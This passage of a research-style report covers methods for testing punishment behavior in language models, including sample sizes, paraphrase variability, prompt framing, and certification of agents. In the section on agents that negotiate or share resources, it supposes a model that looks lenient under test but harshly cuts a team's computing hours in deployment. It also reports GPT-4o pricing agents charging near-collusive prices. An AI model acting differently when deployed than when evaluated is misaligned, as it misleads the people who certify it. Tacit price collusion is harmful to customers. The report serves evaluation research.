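*p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two punishment rates, and 7.84 comes from the chosen power and significance level. For rates of 10 and 20 percent, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01 = 196, or about 200 trials. Telling 10 percent from 15 percent would take about 680. If the program can't read 20 percent of the replies, the experimenter needs 250 trials to get 200 readable ones, but more trials wouldn't show what the model would have chosen in the unreadable ones.

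Two hundred replies to one prompt show how the model responds to that prompt. It would be a mistake to assume they also show how it would respond to another wording, because they all share whatever is peculiar to the original wording. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) compares mistakes of this kind to the "fixed-effect fallacy" in psychology, in which researchers treat a few examples as if they were the only ones that mattered.

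Suppose a model's average punishment rate across all reasonable paraphrases is 20 percent, and the rates for individual paraphrases have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If the experimenter collects 200 replies to one randomly chosen paraphrase, the typical error in estimating the average is about 15 points. Collecting 2,000 replies to the same paraphrase leaves the error at about 15 points, but spreading 200 replies evenly across 20 randomly chosen paraphrases reduces it to about 4.

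Paraphrasing a prompt can change a model's behavior substantially. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) tested whether models follow an answer that the prompt has already filled in. The wording of the line that presented this default mattered more than which model was playing. Models followed the default less when the line gave them permission to change it and more when the line read like an instruction. Two experimenters who used different versions could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether the same model is easily led.

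When comparing names for the punishment option, the experimenter should use every paraphrase with every name, so that a paraphrase that makes the model more lenient in general affects both sides of the comparison. The experimenter should also report the punishment rate for each paraphrase, because an average of 20 percent could come from 20 paraphrases that each give about 20 percent or from 4 that give 100 and 16 that give 0. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for tests of accuracy, where an average can hide that a model gets the same question right in one wording and wrong in another.

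A complete experiment is still fairly small, at 1,600 replies per model, not counting any separate test of rewards. Three names for the punishment option, two partners, 20 paraphrases and 10 replies to each prompt make 1,200 replies. A version in which the model can withhold a bonus adds 400.

### Agents that negotiate or share resources

A model that avoids an option only because it is labeled "punish" may stop avoiding it in working software that doesn't use the word. Suppose a company uses a model to divide computing time between teams. In a test, the model seldom chose to "punish" a team that had exceeded its share. In the actual system, it enters each team's hours for the following week into a form. If the model had avoided only the word, it could now cut the offending team's hours severely, despite looking lenient in the test. A model averse to the act of punishing might do the same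 if it treated a smaller allocation as withholding a benefit.

Instructions can also change how models compete over money. Lu and colleagues had pairs of GPT-4o agents repeatedly set prices for competing products. The competitive price was $1.47, and the price that would maximise their joint profit was $1.93. Agents that were warned in the prompt against undermining profits charged $1.84 on average. Those that were encouraged to use riskier strategies, and told that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales, charged $1.53. Neither prompt included instructions to cooperate or to punish a rival for undercutting.

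Training a model to maximise its own points can have surprising effects on punishment. Lu and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-4o to do this, using 400 examples of a prisoner's dilemma. In the ultimatum game, this copy rejected every offer of 15 points out of 100, although accepting would have earned it 5 points more. One possible reason is that the correct response to RIGHT in the training examples was always EAST, and in the ultimatum game EAST meant rejecting the offer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the copy accepted every offer of 40. But it shows how training could make even a neutral option name influence a model's choices, an effect that would disappear if the option were renamed.

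Another copy learned to give equal weight to its own payoff and to what would happen if both players acted as it did. After training, it rejected the offer of 15 points 98 percent of the time, up from 46 percent. Chen and colleagues report that this kind of training also raised GPT-4o's score for resisting attempts to extract harmful content from 0.22 to 0.84. The training wasn't designed to teach harm avoidance, but the model became safer by this measure and more willing to punish. So a developer can't assume that an agent that reliably refuses harmful requests will be lenient in a negotiation.

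Chen and colleagues propose that evaluators certify an agent for a particular model version, system prompt, set of tools and area of use, and test it again when any of these changes. A test of punishment would have to use the same forms, commands and instructions that the agent will have at work, and include partners who sometimes break an agreement.
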